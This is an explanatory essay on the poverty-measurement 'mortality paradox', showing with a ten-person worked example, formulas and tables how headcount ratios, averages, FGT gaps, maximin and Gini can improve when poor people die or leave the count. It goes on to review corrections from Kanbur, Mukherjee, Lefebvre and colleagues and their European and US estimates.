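# Welfare objectives that improve when the worst-off die or vanish

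## How a death can lower measured poverty

Governments and international agencies use summary figures such as the poverty rate or average income to judge how a population is doing. Most poverty figures cover only people who are alive and on record at the time of the count. These figures can therefore improve when poor people die or drop out of the records, even if nobody is better off.

Between 1990 and 2000, the share of Botswana's people in extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5%, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6. Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) open *Too Young to Die* with these two trends and ask whether deprivation in Botswana went up or down. Judged by the poverty rate alone, it went down.

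Poverty fell as mortality rose, but the figures do not show that deaths caused the fall. Baland and colleagues link the rise in mortality to the spread of HIV, but they do not separate the deaths of poor people from other deaths, because data on mortality by income group are often missing. Their yearly poverty rates are also straight-line estimates between less frequent ones. By a rough calculation that ignores births and assumes nobody's income changed, deaths alone would have produced the fall only if poor people had been about 17% less likely than everyone else to survive the decade. That gap is very wide, so some people probably did escape poverty in those years, but how much the deaths added to the fall, if anything, is unknown.

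### The basic measures

A poverty line is the lowest income that whoever sets it considers acceptable. The headcount ratio, often written H, is the share of living people whose income is below the line. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, calls it the most basic poverty measure, and it is the one usually reported in the news. The Botswana percentages are headcount ratios with a line of $1.90 a day. The Bank's line is now $3 a day, and the World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, about one in ten worldwide, were in extreme poverty in 2024. When the Bank raised the line from $2.15 in June 2025, its estimate of the number of extremely poor people rose by 125 million, though, as Our World in Data (2025) pointed out, the world had not become poorer.

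In a hypothetical population of ten people, incomes are 2, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26 and 35, and the poverty line is 10. Three of the ten are poor, so the headcount ratio is 30%.

A person's poverty gap is how far their income falls short of the poverty line, as a fraction of the line. The person with an income of 2 is 8 short of the line of 10, so their gap is 0.8. Anyone at or above the line has a gap of zero.

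| Income | Poverty gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 12 to 35 (seven people) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all ten | 0.13 | 0.081 |

The economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke built a family of measures out of these gaps in 1984, now known as the FGT measures. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, trace the idea to a study of food poverty in Kenya, for which Thorbecke and Greer wanted something better than a count of the poor. To compute an FGT measure, raise each poor person's gap to a power, alpha, add up the results, and divide by the whole population, poor or not:

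FGT = (1/n) × sum over the poor of ((z − y)/z)^alpha

Here n is the number of people, z is the poverty line and y is a poor person's income. When alpha is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount ratio. When alpha is 1, it gives the average poverty gap, which is 0.13 for the ten people. When alpha is 2, it gives 0.081. The person with an income of 2 then counts four times as much as the person with an income of 6, because their gap is twice as large. Foster and colleagues note that as alpha grows without limit, only the condition of the poorest matters.

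Two other measures are common outside poverty statistics. The average is everyone's total income, health or satisfaction divided by the number of people; average income here is 16. The maximin rule scores a society by its worst-off member, so this population scores 2 on income. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* connects that rule with the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted social and economic inequalities arranged to benefit the least advantaged.

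Suppose the person with an income of 2 dies and nothing else changes. Two of the nine survivors are poor, so the headcount ratio drops from 30% to 22.2%. The average income, the lowest income and both gap measures also improve, even though none of the survivors has gained anything.

### Sen's objection, and the fault that survived it

Economists had also been unhappy with the headcount ratio because it ignores how poor the poor are. Amartya Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, proposed a new measure to avoid the shortcomings of those in use, mainly this one. Sen wanted a poverty measure to rise whenever a poor person's income falls or a poor person's money goes to someone richer. The headcount ratio fails both requirements. If the lowest income among the ten falls from 2 to 1, the ratio stays at 30%. If both units instead go to the person on 9, who then has 11, the ratio falls to 20%, although only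 the poorest person has lost income.

Sen's own index weights each poor person's shortfall by rank. Among the ten people, the poorest person's shortfall of 8 counts three times, the shortfall of 4 counts twice and the shortfall of 1 counts once, for a total of 33. Sen then scales the total so that, if all the poor had the same income, the index would equal the headcount ratio multiplied by their average gap. The result here is 0.165. If the lowest income drops from 2 to 1, the index rises to 0.18, as Sen intended. If that person dies instead, the index falls to 0.067.

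In their working paper *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (2003), Kanbur and Mukherjee began with Sen's criticism and then described a paradox they thought was perhaps even more glaring, that measured poverty goes down when a poor person dies. Measures that respond to the depth of poverty, such as the FGT family, have the same problem. Kanbur and Mukherjee attributed it to the standard measures being snapshots, computed only from people alive and recorded at one moment. Sen's weights and the FGT powers change how much each person in the snapshot counts, but they don't add back anyone who has died. Kanbur and Mukherjee's remedy was to keep counting people who die early.

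Kanbur and Mukherjee were not the first to notice that removing people can make a statistic look better. They cite the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued in 1989 that anyone who wants the highest average utility must end up recommending death for everybody below the average. They also mention health economics, where the early death of poor people in bad health raises a society's average health. Their contribution was to apply the point to the measures that governments and aid agencies use every day. In the abstract of the published article (2007), they refer more narrowly to the death of a poor person "because of poverty". The arithmetic is the same whatever the cause of death, but the narrower wording picks out the cases that are hardest to excuse, in which people die of poverty and the poverty rate improves as a result.

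Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, gave the most useful definition of the problem by restating it in terms of survival rates. The mortality paradox is that measured poverty falls as poor people's chances of survival worsen. Their model follows a group of people from youth into old age. In the extreme case, every poor person dies before old age, nobody's income changes, and the poverty rate among the old is zero. They call the people absent from such a count the "missing" poor.

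Deaths distort the headcount ratio only if death rates differ by income. If the same proportion of people die at every income, the share of survivors who are poor does not change. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, attribute the distortion to the correlation between income and the risk of dying. Most studies find that people with lower incomes die earlier, and the gain in life expectancy from extra income is largest at the lowest incomes.

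The other qualification, from Lefèbvre and colleagues, is that FGT measures with alpha above zero, which account for the depth of poverty, can rise or fall when more poor people die. Kanbur and Mukherjee therefore went too far in writing as though the death of any poor person lowers every standard measure. The person on 9, for example, has a gap of 0.1, which is smaller than the population's average of 0.13, so their death raises the average gap slightly, to 0.133, even as the headcount ratio falls to 22.2%. The paradox is therefore most reliable for the very poorest, who are also the people a poverty measure ought to protect most.

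### Dying, leaving the count and never being born

The headcount ratio is 22.2% whenever the person on 2 is missing, whether they died or are missing for some other reason.

If the person has died, they have lost the years they would otherwise have lived. How bad that is depends on how good those years would have been, and on how one compares living a year in poverty with not living it.

A person who leaves the count without dying may be exactly as poor as before. They may have emigrated, an agency may have ruled them ineligible, or a clerk may have lost their file. A footnote in Sen's 1976 paper gives an early example, Friedrich Engels's complaint about the New Poor Law, which restricted poor relief in nineteenth-century England. Before the law there had been three to four million paupers. Afterwards only one million were counted, though the rest were still poor.

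If the person was never born, nobody has lost anything. Philosophers disagree far more about whether a population is better or worse without a poor person who might have existed than about whether it is bad for a poor person to die young. The first question belongs to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes.

"Exit" here means any way a person can stop being counted, including death, departure, exclusion and the loss of records. It does not cover people who were never born, because they were never counted.

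Writers on population have long had reason to distinguish deaths from missing births. Lefebvre and colleagues recall that Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that poverty holds population down because poor people have fewer children, expecting to struggle to raise them, and because they die early. Both would reduce the number of poor people counted in a later survey. Modern evidence supports Malthus on early deaths but contradicts him on births. The two are easy to confuse because a phrase like "missing women" covers both, referring to places where parents abort female pregnancies or kill infant daughters. Both practices lower the number of females counted in a census, but only infanticide removes someone who had already been born.

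Which correction is sensible also depends on this distinction. Kanbur and Mukherjee designed theirs for deaths and said that migration was beyond its scope. For migrants, they tentatively suggested filling in the years a person spends elsewhere with an income exactly at the poverty line, so that those years add nothing to measured poverty. Doing the same for a poor person who had died would leave out the loss they wanted to record. Neither method would add Engels's paupers to the data, though an honest survey could have done so by asking about their incomes.

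### Reporting a figure and aiming at it

Researchers and journalists use the World Bank's headcount ratio to learn how the world is doing. According to Our World in Data, the United Nations also relies on it to track progress towards ending extreme poverty by 2030. The mortality paradox causes a different problem for each use.

Someone comparing poverty rates between two countries, or between two years in one country, may take a lower rate as a sign that poor people are doing better when in fact fewer of them have lived to be counted. Publishing life expectancy next to the poverty rate helps, and for Botswana it would have been enough to prevent this misreading, but it does not correct the poverty rate itself. In an example from Lefebvre and colleagues, a famine reduces life expectancy in the year it strikes, so an index that combines life expectancy with income falls. In the following years,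 both components of the index describe the survivors, who are less deprived on average than the population was before the famine, and the index improves.

People may also act differently once they earn credit for moving a figure. In *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment* (1973), Sen wrote about India's campaign to remove poverty and noted that the headcount ratio gave policymakers a reason to concentrate on people just below the line. Among the ten people, giving two units of income to the person on 9 lifts them over the line and cuts the ratio from 30% to 20%, while giving seven units to the person on 2 brings them only to 9 and leaves the ratio at 30%. Sen thought the rural development schemes of the time, which focused on small farmers who looked "potentially viable", reflected much the same thinking.

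Sen's reasoning about who gets help also applies to who survives. Suppose a clinic keeps the person on 2 alive without raising their income. An official judged on the headcount ratio will report 30% if the clinic stays open and 22.2% if it closes and the patient dies. This can do harm even if the official wants no one to die, because money for the clinic never improves the number on which the official's career depends, while money spent on the person on 9 does.

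## Testing whether an objective rewards a person's removal

Anyone choosing a measure can look for this problem before a clinic's budget depends on it. The removal test takes one person out of the population, leaves everyone else unchanged, and checks whether the score improves:

1. Compute the score for the whole population.
2. Delete one person's record and leave every other record as it was.
3. Compute the score again, along with anything in it that depends on who is present, such as a poverty line set as a share of the median income.
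4. Put the person back and repeat for everyone else.

A rise in an average counts as an improvement, as does a fall in a poverty measure. For a snapshot measure, the same test applies however a person leaves the population.

Statisticians who protect confidential data make a similar calculation. In *Differentially Private Computation of the Gini Index for Income Inequality*, Lan and Reiter (2025) work out how much adding, deleting or altering one person's record can change the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. If one record can change the published figure a lot, the figure could reveal that person's income. They need only the size of the change, whereas the removal test also depends on its direction.

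### Averages

Call the average m and the number of people n. The total is then n × m, and once a person with income x has gone, the average is (n × m − x)/(n − 1). Subtracting the old average gives the change:

change in the average = (m − x)/(n − 1)

The average therefore rises whenever someone below it is removed. The ten people in the earlier example have incomes of 2, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26 and 35, with an average of 16. Removing the person with 2 raises the average to 17.6. Removing the person with 14, who isn't poor, raises it to 16.2. In a country of millions, removing one such person raises the average only slightly, but a policy can affect many people at once.

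The reward continues after the first round. Removing the five people below 16 raises the average to 23.4, and three of the five survivors are below this new average. Removing those three raises it to 30.5. The average keeps rising until only the person on 35 is left.

### Poverty rates and poverty gaps

An FGT measure is an average too, so the same algebra applies. Writing P for the measure:

change in P = (P − own gap^alpha)/(n − 1)

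A lower P is better, so removing a poor person improves the score only if that person's own term is larger than P.

Every poor person's term in the headcount ratio is 1. The ratio is below 1 unless everybody is poor, so removing any poor person lowers it. Removing someone lowers the average gap only if their term exceeds 0.13, which in this population means an income below 8.7. Removing the person on 2 cuts the average gap from 0.13 to 0.056, and removing the person on 6 cuts it to 0.1. The person on 9 is above the cut-off, so removing them raises the average gap. It also raises the squared-gap measure, from 0.081 to 0.089.

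Raising alpha narrows the group of poor people whose removal improves the score. The cut-off is an income of about 7.2 at alpha 2 and about 5.4 at alpha 4, so at alpha 4 removing the person on 6 no longer improves the score. But removing the poorest person improves the score more as alpha rises. Removing the person on 2 lowers the headcount ratio by 26%, the average gap by 57% and the squared-gap measure by 77%. Removing that person improves the score at any alpha, because the poorest person always has the largest term, and the largest term is above the average unless everyone is equally poor.

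The formula also shows that Kanbur and Mukherjee's claim about the death of any poor person holds for the poorest person, whom they remove in their worked example, but fails for the person on 9 whenever alpha is 1 or more. Removing the person on 9 does lower Sen's index, from 0.165 to 0.148, because Sen weights shortfalls by rank and the two poorer people each move down a rank.

Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière (2013), in *FGT Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, proved the matching result for whole groups. When survival worsens in one income group, measured poverty among the old falls if the people who died would have been poorer, on average, than the survivors, and rises if they would have been less poor. Incomes in their model can change between youth and old age, so the comparison depends on the poverty the dead would have faced in old age, not their poverty in youth. In data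 for 11 European countries, they found that the standard measures generally understated poverty, and that measures accounting for the depth of poverty understated it more.

Whether removing a person improves the figure also depends on everyone else's income. Suppose a programme lifts the person on 2 to 12. The average gap falls to 0.05. The person on 9 has a gap of 0.1, which is now above the average, so removing them would lower the figure to 0.044. Running the test only on this year's data can therefore miss people whose deaths would improve next year's figure.

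Removing someone who is not poor raises an FGT measure whenever anybody is poor. If the person on 35 emigrates, for example, the headcount ratio rises from 30% to 33.3%, though no one has become poorer. Conversely, Hassoun (2010), in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, objects that the standard indices fall when the only change is the arrival of a person who is not poor.

All of this assumes a fixed poverty line. Poverty measures in the European Union typically set the line at 60% of a country's median income, as *Generalized Poverty-gap Orderings* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) points out. The median for the ten people is 15, so the line would be 9 and two people would fall below it, a poverty rate of 20%. Removing the person on 2 raises the median to 16 and the line to 9.6. The person on 9 now counts as poor, and the rate rises to 22.2%. In a large population, the line would move so little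 that losing a poor person would usually still lower the rate, but the tester has to recompute the line to check.

### Sums, minimums and inequality

"The extent of poverty" can mean the total amount of poverty or the amount relative to the size of the population. Subramanian (2002), in *Counting the poor*, thought economists had neglected this distinction. Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2002), in *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement*, set out versions of the FGT measures that add up the terms without dividing by n. The result is the number of poor people when alpha is 0, and the sum of their gaps when alpha is 1, which is 1.3 for the ten people. Bossert and colleagues also argue for adding up gaps, after adjusting them for severity, because they think the presence of rich people should not affect how much poverty there is.

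Unlike averages, sums of gaps don't change when rich people join or leave the population, but they do worse on the removal test. Each poor person adds to the total, so removing any of them improves the score. This includes the person on 9, whose removal would worsen an average because their gap is smaller than average. A population can reach the best possible score, zero, by having no poor people or by having no people at all.

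Removing a person from a sum of welfare subtracts their welfare from the total, so the total rises if their welfare is negative. The result therefore depends on where the scale puts zero. A variant subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up. Adding a person then raises the sum only if their welfare is above that level, and removing anyone below it also raises the sum. With income standing in for welfare and a critical level of 5, the ten people score 110, and removing the person with an income of 2 raises the score to 113. Bossert and colleagues modelled their poverty measure on this kind of sum, using the poverty line as the critical level and leaving out everyone above it.

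Under maximin, removing the person on 2 raises the score from 2 to 6, and removing anybody else leaves it at 2.

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. It is the average difference between two people's incomes divided by twice the average income. Lan and Reiter compute it by ranking people from the poorest (i = 1) to the richest (i = n):

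Gini = sum of (2i − n − 1) × income of person i, divided by n × (n − 1) × average income

The Gini index for the ten people is 0.363. Removing the person with an income of 2 lowers it to 0.302, and removing the person with 35 lowers it to 0.332. Removing the person with 6 or the person with 9 also lowers it, while removing any of the six people with incomes from 12 to 26 raises it. *New Bias Calibration for Robust Estimation in Small Areas* (2021) gives a formula for the Gini after a small share of people with a given income is added. Differentiating it shows the same pattern in large populations. Losing people at either extreme reduces inequality, and losing people at the percentile (1 + Gini)/2, here about the 68th, increases it most. In the limiting case that Lan and Reiter describe, one person holds all the income, and removing that person takes the index from 1 to 0, its lowest possible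 value, even though everyone left has nothing.

| Measure | Change on removing one person | Whose removal improves the score | Among the ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | (average − own income)/(n − 1) | Anyone below the average | 2, 6, 9, 12, 14 |
| Headcount ratio (H) | (H − 1)/(n − 1) if poor, H/(n − 1) if not | Any poor person, unless everyone is poor | 2, 6, 9 |
| FGT, alpha above 0 | (P − own gap^alpha)/(n − 1) | Poor people whose term exceeds P | 2, 6 (at alpha 1 or 2) |
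| Sum of gaps | Minus own gap | Any poor person | 2, 6, 9 |
| Sum of welfare | Minus own welfare | Anyone with negative welfare | Nobody, if income stands for welfare |
| Critical-level sum | Critical level − own welfare | Anyone below the critical level | 2, if the level is 5 |
| Maximin | Next-lowest − lowest for the worst-off person, otherwise 0 | The worst-off person, if nobody ties with them | 2 |
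| Gini index | Depends on the whole distribution | People near either extreme | 2, 6, 9, 35 |

### Non-poor, poor or dead

The removal test compares a person's presence with their absence. A programme designer can usually also make the person better off, and a useful objective has to rank all the options sensibly. The three-status test holds everyone else's income fixed and scores the population with one person non-poor, then poor, then dead.

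Take the other nine people as they are, and let the tenth have an income of 12, have an income of 2, or die.

| Measure | Non-poor (12) | Poor (2) | Dead | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 17.0 | 16.0 | 17.6 | Dead, non-poor, poor |
| Headcount ratio | 20% | 30% | 22.2% | Non-poor, dead, poor |
| Average gap | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.056 | Non-poor, dead, poor |
| Sum of gaps | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | Non-poor and dead tie, then poor |
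| Lowest income | 6 | 2 | 6 | Non-poor and dead tie, then poor |
| Total income | 170 | 160 | 158 | Non-poor, poor, dead |

Average income does worst on this test. It ranks the person's death above their escape from poverty, because an income of 12 is still below the average of the other nine. The sum of gaps and the lowest income score the two outcomes equally, so an agency judged on either measure gets the same credit for letting the person die as for lifting them out of poverty, and may find letting them die cheaper. The headcount ratio and the average gap rank escape above death, but they still rank death above continued poverty, so they reward the death of anyone the agency has no means of lifting over the line.

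Economists who agree that the standard measures are wrong disagree about how death should compare with poverty. Lefèbvre and colleagues describe two positions. The first is that a poverty measure should record only poverty, and a death should leave it where it would have been had the person lived. A person who would have stayed poor then counts the same dead as alive. The second, which they take from Sen, is that dying early is itself a serious deprivation and should therefore raise measured poverty. Kanbur and Mukherjee prefer to assume that a person is "better off alive", though they allow in a footnote that someone might regard a poor person's death as a release from misery. The test can't settle this disagreement, but applying it requires a measure's designer to state how death and poverty should be ranked. None of these positions supports ranking a person's death as equal to or better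 than a decent life for that person.

The test also works for measures of whole lives if a death shortens a person's record instead of deleting it, since deletion would mean the person never lived. Kanbur and Mukherjee consider a measure that averages each person's poverty over the years they lived. They compare two populations that are identical except that the poorest person lives for two periods in one and one period in the other. The earlier death does not raise measured poverty.

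Suppose a measure averages each person's poverty gap over the periods they live. Someone with a gap of 0.8 in youth averages 0.4 if they are non-poor in old age, 0.8 if they stay poor and 0.8 if they die before old age, so death scores the same as continued poverty. Someone who is non-poor in youth averages 0 if they stay non-poor, 0.4 if they fall to a gap of 0.8 in old age and 0 if they die before then, so an early death scores as well as a long life without poverty. Including the dead in the measure is therefore not enough if it leaves out the years after their death.

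### What a pass leaves open

Total income passes the removal test for all ten people and puts the three statuses in the order most people would choose. It is still a poor guide to poverty, because moving one unit of income from the person with 2 to the person with 35 leaves the total at 160.

Testing people one at a time can also give a false pass. If the two poorest people each had an income of 2 and the next poorest had 6, removing either of the two would leave the maximin score at 2, but removing both would raise it to 6. A tester should therefore try removing groups as well, particularly groups that a single policy would affect, such as the patients of one clinic or the residents of one district.

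Deaths also change other people's incomes, which the test holds fixed. Surveys often calculate each person's income by dividing a household's income among its members. Suppose a family of four lives on 32, or 8 each, with the poverty line at 10. Deleting the record of a child who earns nothing leaves three people on 8, all still poor, and total income appears to fall by 8. If the child really dies, the same 32 is divided among three people, who now have 10.67 each and are no longer poor. To catch this, the tester has to divide the household's income again among the survivors. Total income, which passed both tests, then stays at 32 despite the child's death.

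## Adding the missing poor back into the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee proposed keeping people who die early in the count and assigning them an income. If the person with an income of 2 in the ten-person example dies but stays in the data at that income, the headcount ratio remains 30% and the average gap 0.13, so the death doesn't count as a reduction in poverty. Anyone applying this correction has to decide how long the dead stay in the reference population (the people, living or dead, over whom a measure is computed) and what income to assign them. The choice of income can change the figure by more than the original bias.

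### How long the dead stay in

Kanbur and Mukherjee doubt that poverty deaths in the Middle Ages should affect a poverty figure today, so their reference population is everyone born in the last L years, where L is a normative lifespan. They set L near the top of what people in rich countries now reach and suggest about 80 years, though they admit that the exact number is arbitrary.

Estimating what each dead person would be earning today is difficult, so Kanbur and Mukherjee illustrate the method with a simplified population. Nobody's income changes, and whenever someone dies, one new person takes their place at the same income. If poor people live 40 years and L is 80, then for every living poor person there is another who was born within the last 80 years and has already died. Each living poor person therefore counts twice. More generally, someone whose income group lives l years gets a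 weight of L/l:

corrected FGT = sum of (L/l) × gap^alpha, divided by the sum of (L/l)

Suppose half the living are poor, and poor people live 40 years while everyone else lives 80. The poor then get a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1, which raises the headcount ratio from one half to two thirds.

Kanbur and Mukherjee round every weight up to a whole number, which distorts the results. A lifespan of 79 years gives a weight of 1.01, which rounds up to 2, so poor people who live to 79 get the same weight as those who live to 40. Without the rounding, L cancels out because it is a factor in every weight, and the corrected headcount ratio is the share of poor people among births instead of among the living. In the example, two poor people are born for every person who is not poor.

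The definition also drops poor people from the reference population while they are still alive. A poor person who turns 81 was born more than 80 years ago, so they are no longer counted and the figure improves. Setting L at or above the longest lifespan avoids this and, without the rounding, does not change the result in Kanbur and Mukherjee's simplified population.

### What income to give them

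To compare ways of assigning incomes, Lefebvre and colleagues used their model of youth and old age, in which everyone lives through youth but poorer people are less likely to reach old age. They then defined two conditions that a poverty rate among the old might satisfy:

- **Robustness to Mortality Changes:** if survival worsens in any income group, measured poverty stays the same.
- **No Mobility Same Poverty:** if nobody's income changes between youth and old age, the poverty rate is the same at both ages.

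Any measure that meets Robustness to Mortality Changes also meets No Mobility Same Poverty. Suppose incomes never change and everyone reaches old age. The poverty rates at the two ages are equal, because the same people are in both groups. Now let some people die before old age. The rate among the young doesn't change, since everyone lives through youth, and under Robustness to Mortality Changes the rate among the old doesn't change either. The two rates are therefore still equal, whatever the pattern of deaths. The reverse holds only if incomes never change. No Mobility Same Poverty is easier to check, and a measure that fails it also fails Robustness to Mortality Changes.

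The ordinary headcount ratio can fall because poor people die at higher rates than others. Take 100 young people, of whom 20 are poor, and suppose that 60% of the poor and 90% of the others reach old age. If incomes never change, 12 poor people and 72 others survive, and the poverty rate drops from 20% to 14.3%. Counting the dead at their past incomes adds back 8 poor people and 8 others, which returns the rate to 20%. The dead from both groups have to be counted, because adding back only the poor would give 20 out of 92, or 21.7%.

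Assigning the dead their past incomes works less well when people move in and out of poverty. Suppose that 80% of the young poor would still be poor in old age, and that 5% of the other young people would become poor. If everyone had survived, the poverty rate in old age would again have been 20%. Among the survivors it is 15.7%, and including the dead at their past incomes raises it to 21.2%. This is too high, mainly because some of the poor people who died would have escaped poverty.

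Lefèbvre and colleagues found that for a correction to be robust across the whole FGT family, the dead in each income group must face the same expected poverty as that group's survivors. A statistician can ensure this by giving the dead the survivors' range of incomes, which yields exactly 20% in the example. But this assumes that the dead would have fared as well as survivors who started on the same income. People often lose their jobs to illness before they die of it, so the dead might well have been poorer than those survivors.

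| Treatment of the 16 dead | Poverty rate if incomes never change | Poverty rate if incomes can change |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| Past income | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Same range of incomes as survivors from their group | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Income below the poverty line for all | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Income above the poverty line for all | 12.0% | 13.2% |

As the last row shows, a badly chosen income can make the figure worse than no correction at all.

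### Treating death as a form of poverty

Assigning the dead their past incomes treats being dead as equivalent to living on the same income. Lefebvre and colleagues object that an epidemic could then kill many people and leave measured poverty unchanged, even though the dead lost years they would have wanted to live. They propose assigning everyone who dies early the welfare-neutral income, at which a person would be indifferent between continuing to live and being dead.

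To calculate it, they assume that lifetime welfare is the sum of welfare in each period and that being dead scores zero. The welfare-neutral income is then the income at which a period of life also scores zero, and it is the same for rich and poor. For Belgium, they used a standard formula relating welfare to income:

welfare = 5 × income^0.2 − 15.5

The welfare-neutral income is about 284 euros a year, compared with a poverty line of 10,236 euros. The correction assigns this income to the dead, so each dead person has a poverty gap of 0.97, almost the largest possible, however rich they were. It therefore counts death itself as deprivation. If the welfare-neutral income were above the poverty line, the dead would not count as poor and more deaths would lower the poverty figure. Lefebvre and colleagues accept this, because life at the poverty line would then be worse than death.

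An income of 284 euros a year is 78 cents a day, which nobody in Belgium could live on without help. The number comes from taking a formula fitted at average incomes and extending it far below the incomes of the people it describes. The headcount ratio would be the same for any assigned income below the poverty line, so the exact value matters only for measures of how far below the line people fall.

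The incentives are a bigger problem. Lefebvre and colleagues compare cash transfers to the elderly poor with free health care for people on low incomes. The transfers look better under the ordinary poverty rate, as closing the clinic did in the earlier example. They argue that health care would strongly reduce measured poverty under their correction. This is largely wrong for the headcount ratio, because a poor person who stays poor adds one to the count whether they live or die. In the example where incomes can change, saving the 8 poor people who died lowers the rate from 29.2% to 27.6%. Saving the 8 who died but were not poor lowers it to 21.6%, so an agency would earn almost five times as much credit for saving them.

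Measures of poverty depth reduce this bias. Survival lowers the total by 0.67 for someone with a gap of 0.3 and by 0.97 for someone who is not poor. On the three-status test, the average gap therefore ranks a decent life first, continued poverty second and death last, while the headcount ratio ranks poverty and death equally.

The choice of normal lifespan also matters more with welfare-neutral incomes. If the reference population in the example includes only the people who would have survived at the non-poor's 90% survival rate, instead of everyone, the corrected rate stays at 20% with past incomes and no mobility. With welfare-neutral incomes and mobility, it falls from 29.2% to 21.3%, because it then depends on how many deaths count as early.

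### Old-age poverty in Europe

Lefebvre and colleagues tried both corrections on Belgians aged 60 and over in 2006. Belgium had no life tables by income, so they estimated them from tables by education. They then enlarged each income group to the size it would have if its members lived as long as the highest earners in Flanders. If a group had a remaining life expectancy of 20 years and those earners had 25, the group would grow by a quarter.

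| Belgians aged 60 and over | Original poverty line | Line recomputed with the dead included |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.8% | – |
| Past income | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| Welfare-neutral income | 29.0% | 27.3% |

Counting the missing people at their past incomes raises the poverty rate by about 1 point. Lefebvre and colleagues summarize the further increase from using the welfare-neutral income instead as 6 to 7 points, though the national increase at the original poverty line is 7.3. Most of the total change therefore comes from the decision to treat death as poverty.

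The 1-point rise disappears if the poverty line, which is 60% of median income, falls with the median. It makes more sense to keep the line based on the incomes of the living, because counting the dead doesn't change what someone needs to live decently in Belgium today.

The choice of income also affects comparisons between groups. In Wallonia, the French-speaking south, the uncorrected rate is 18.9% for men and 21.6% for women. With welfare-neutral incomes, the rate is higher for men, at 31.9% compared with 29.4% for women, because more men die early.

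Lefèbvre and colleagues repeated the exercise for 11 European countries in 2007, using each country's highest income class as the standard for survival. At age 60, Estonian men in the lowest income class could expect to live another 11.7 years and those in the highest class another 21.6, so each living man in the lowest class counted 1.85 times. In Sweden the figure was 1.11.

| Headcount ratio, age 60 and over | No correction | Past income | Welfare-neutral income |
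|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 5.5% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| Estonia | 24.5% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Portugal | 24.9% | 25.5% | 27.8% |
| Sweden | 10.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Across the 11 countries, assigning the missing poor their past incomes added between 0.2 and 1.7 points to the poverty rate, enough to move Estonia above Portugal. Assigning them welfare-neutral incomes added between 2.9 and 14 points. The published rates imply that about three quarters of the people counted in the Czech figure of 19% are dead, so reading it as an ordinary poverty rate would greatly overstate how many older Czechs lack money.

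The past-income estimates are probably too low because they use life expectancy at 60. They add back people who died after that age but not those who died at 40 or 50, even though deaths among the poor at those ages also remove future pensioners from the count.

### A test on American states

These European corrections show what the poverty rate would be under assumed survival rates. They do not test whether places where the poor die younger actually report less poverty. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2019), in *Missing Poor in the U.S*, looked for that pattern across American states. Their model gives the old-age poverty rate as

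H = (r × s + d × f)/(r + d)

Here r is the number of poor young people for each young person who is not poor. Among survivors, s is the share of the poor who remain poor, and f is the share of the non-poor who become poor. The mortality differential, d, is the survival rate of the non-poor divided by that of the poor. If 20% of young people are poor, r is 0.25. If s is 0.8 and f is 0.05, old-age poverty is 20% when survival is equal and 15.7% when d is 1.5, as in the group of 100.

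Lefebvre and colleagues combined poverty rates at age 65 and over with estimates of life expectancy by income for 2001 to 2014. American men in the top quarter of incomes lived about 10 years longer than those in the bottom quarter, and women about 5 years longer. The study measured each state's differential by dividing life expectancy in the top quarter by life expectancy in the bottom quarter.

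They first compared changes within states over time, allowing for nationwide changes and, in most versions, for economic conditions, inequality and welfare spending. A 1% larger differential was associated with a 1.6% to 1.9% lower old-age poverty rate. These are relative changes, so a rate of 10% would fall to a little over 9.8%.

This association might not be causal. Poverty could itself widen the mortality gap, for example by overstretching programmes for the poor. To address this, Lefebvre and colleagues used air pollution as an instrument, something that changes the mortality gap but has no other connection with old-age poverty. Fine particles in the air harm poor people more, and states with more of this pollution had wider gaps. Using only the variation in the gap associated with pollution, they estimated that a 1% larger gap lowers old-age poverty by about 9%.

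The estimate is valid only if pollution affects old-age poverty solely through the mortality gap. Lefebvre and colleagues say they are confident of this, but they cannot test it with a single instrument. There is good reason to doubt it, because factories and power stations pollute the air but also provide wages and pensions that keep people out of poverty in old age. A state that lost its industry could have cleaner air and poorer pensioners, which would produce the reported pattern even if deaths had no effect. Controls for state income and unemployment only partly deal with this, because pensions depend on jobs people held decades earlier.

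The estimate is also unstable. Adding health spending and private insurance to the controls raises it from about 9% to 15%. These added controls also weaken the link between pollution and the mortality gap. The usual test statistic for that link falls to 8.4, below the common threshold of 10 for a reliable instrument.

An effect of 9% is too large for the paper's own model. With the values above, a 1% rise in d lowers old-age poverty by about 0.6%, and no choice of values can make the fall larger than 1%. The data use life expectancy instead of d, though, and a small percentage fall in life expectancy can remove a larger percentage of the old. Suppose poor people live to 78 on average, including 14 years after 65. If their life expectancy falls by 1%, or about 0.8 years, and all the lost time comes after 65, the number of poor people over 65 falls by nearly 6%. The model then implies that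 the old-age poverty rate falls by about 3.5%, and by less than 6% for any choice of values. Errors in measuring the mortality gap could have made the simpler estimate of 1.6% to 1.9% too small, but not by enough to justify 9%.

Lefebvre and colleagues then calculated what each state's old-age poverty rate would be if rich and poor lived equally long. The corrections added between 1 and a little over 3 percentage points. Massachusetts went from slightly above Maryland to below it, because Maryland has the wider mortality gap. New Jersey and Nevada also changed places.

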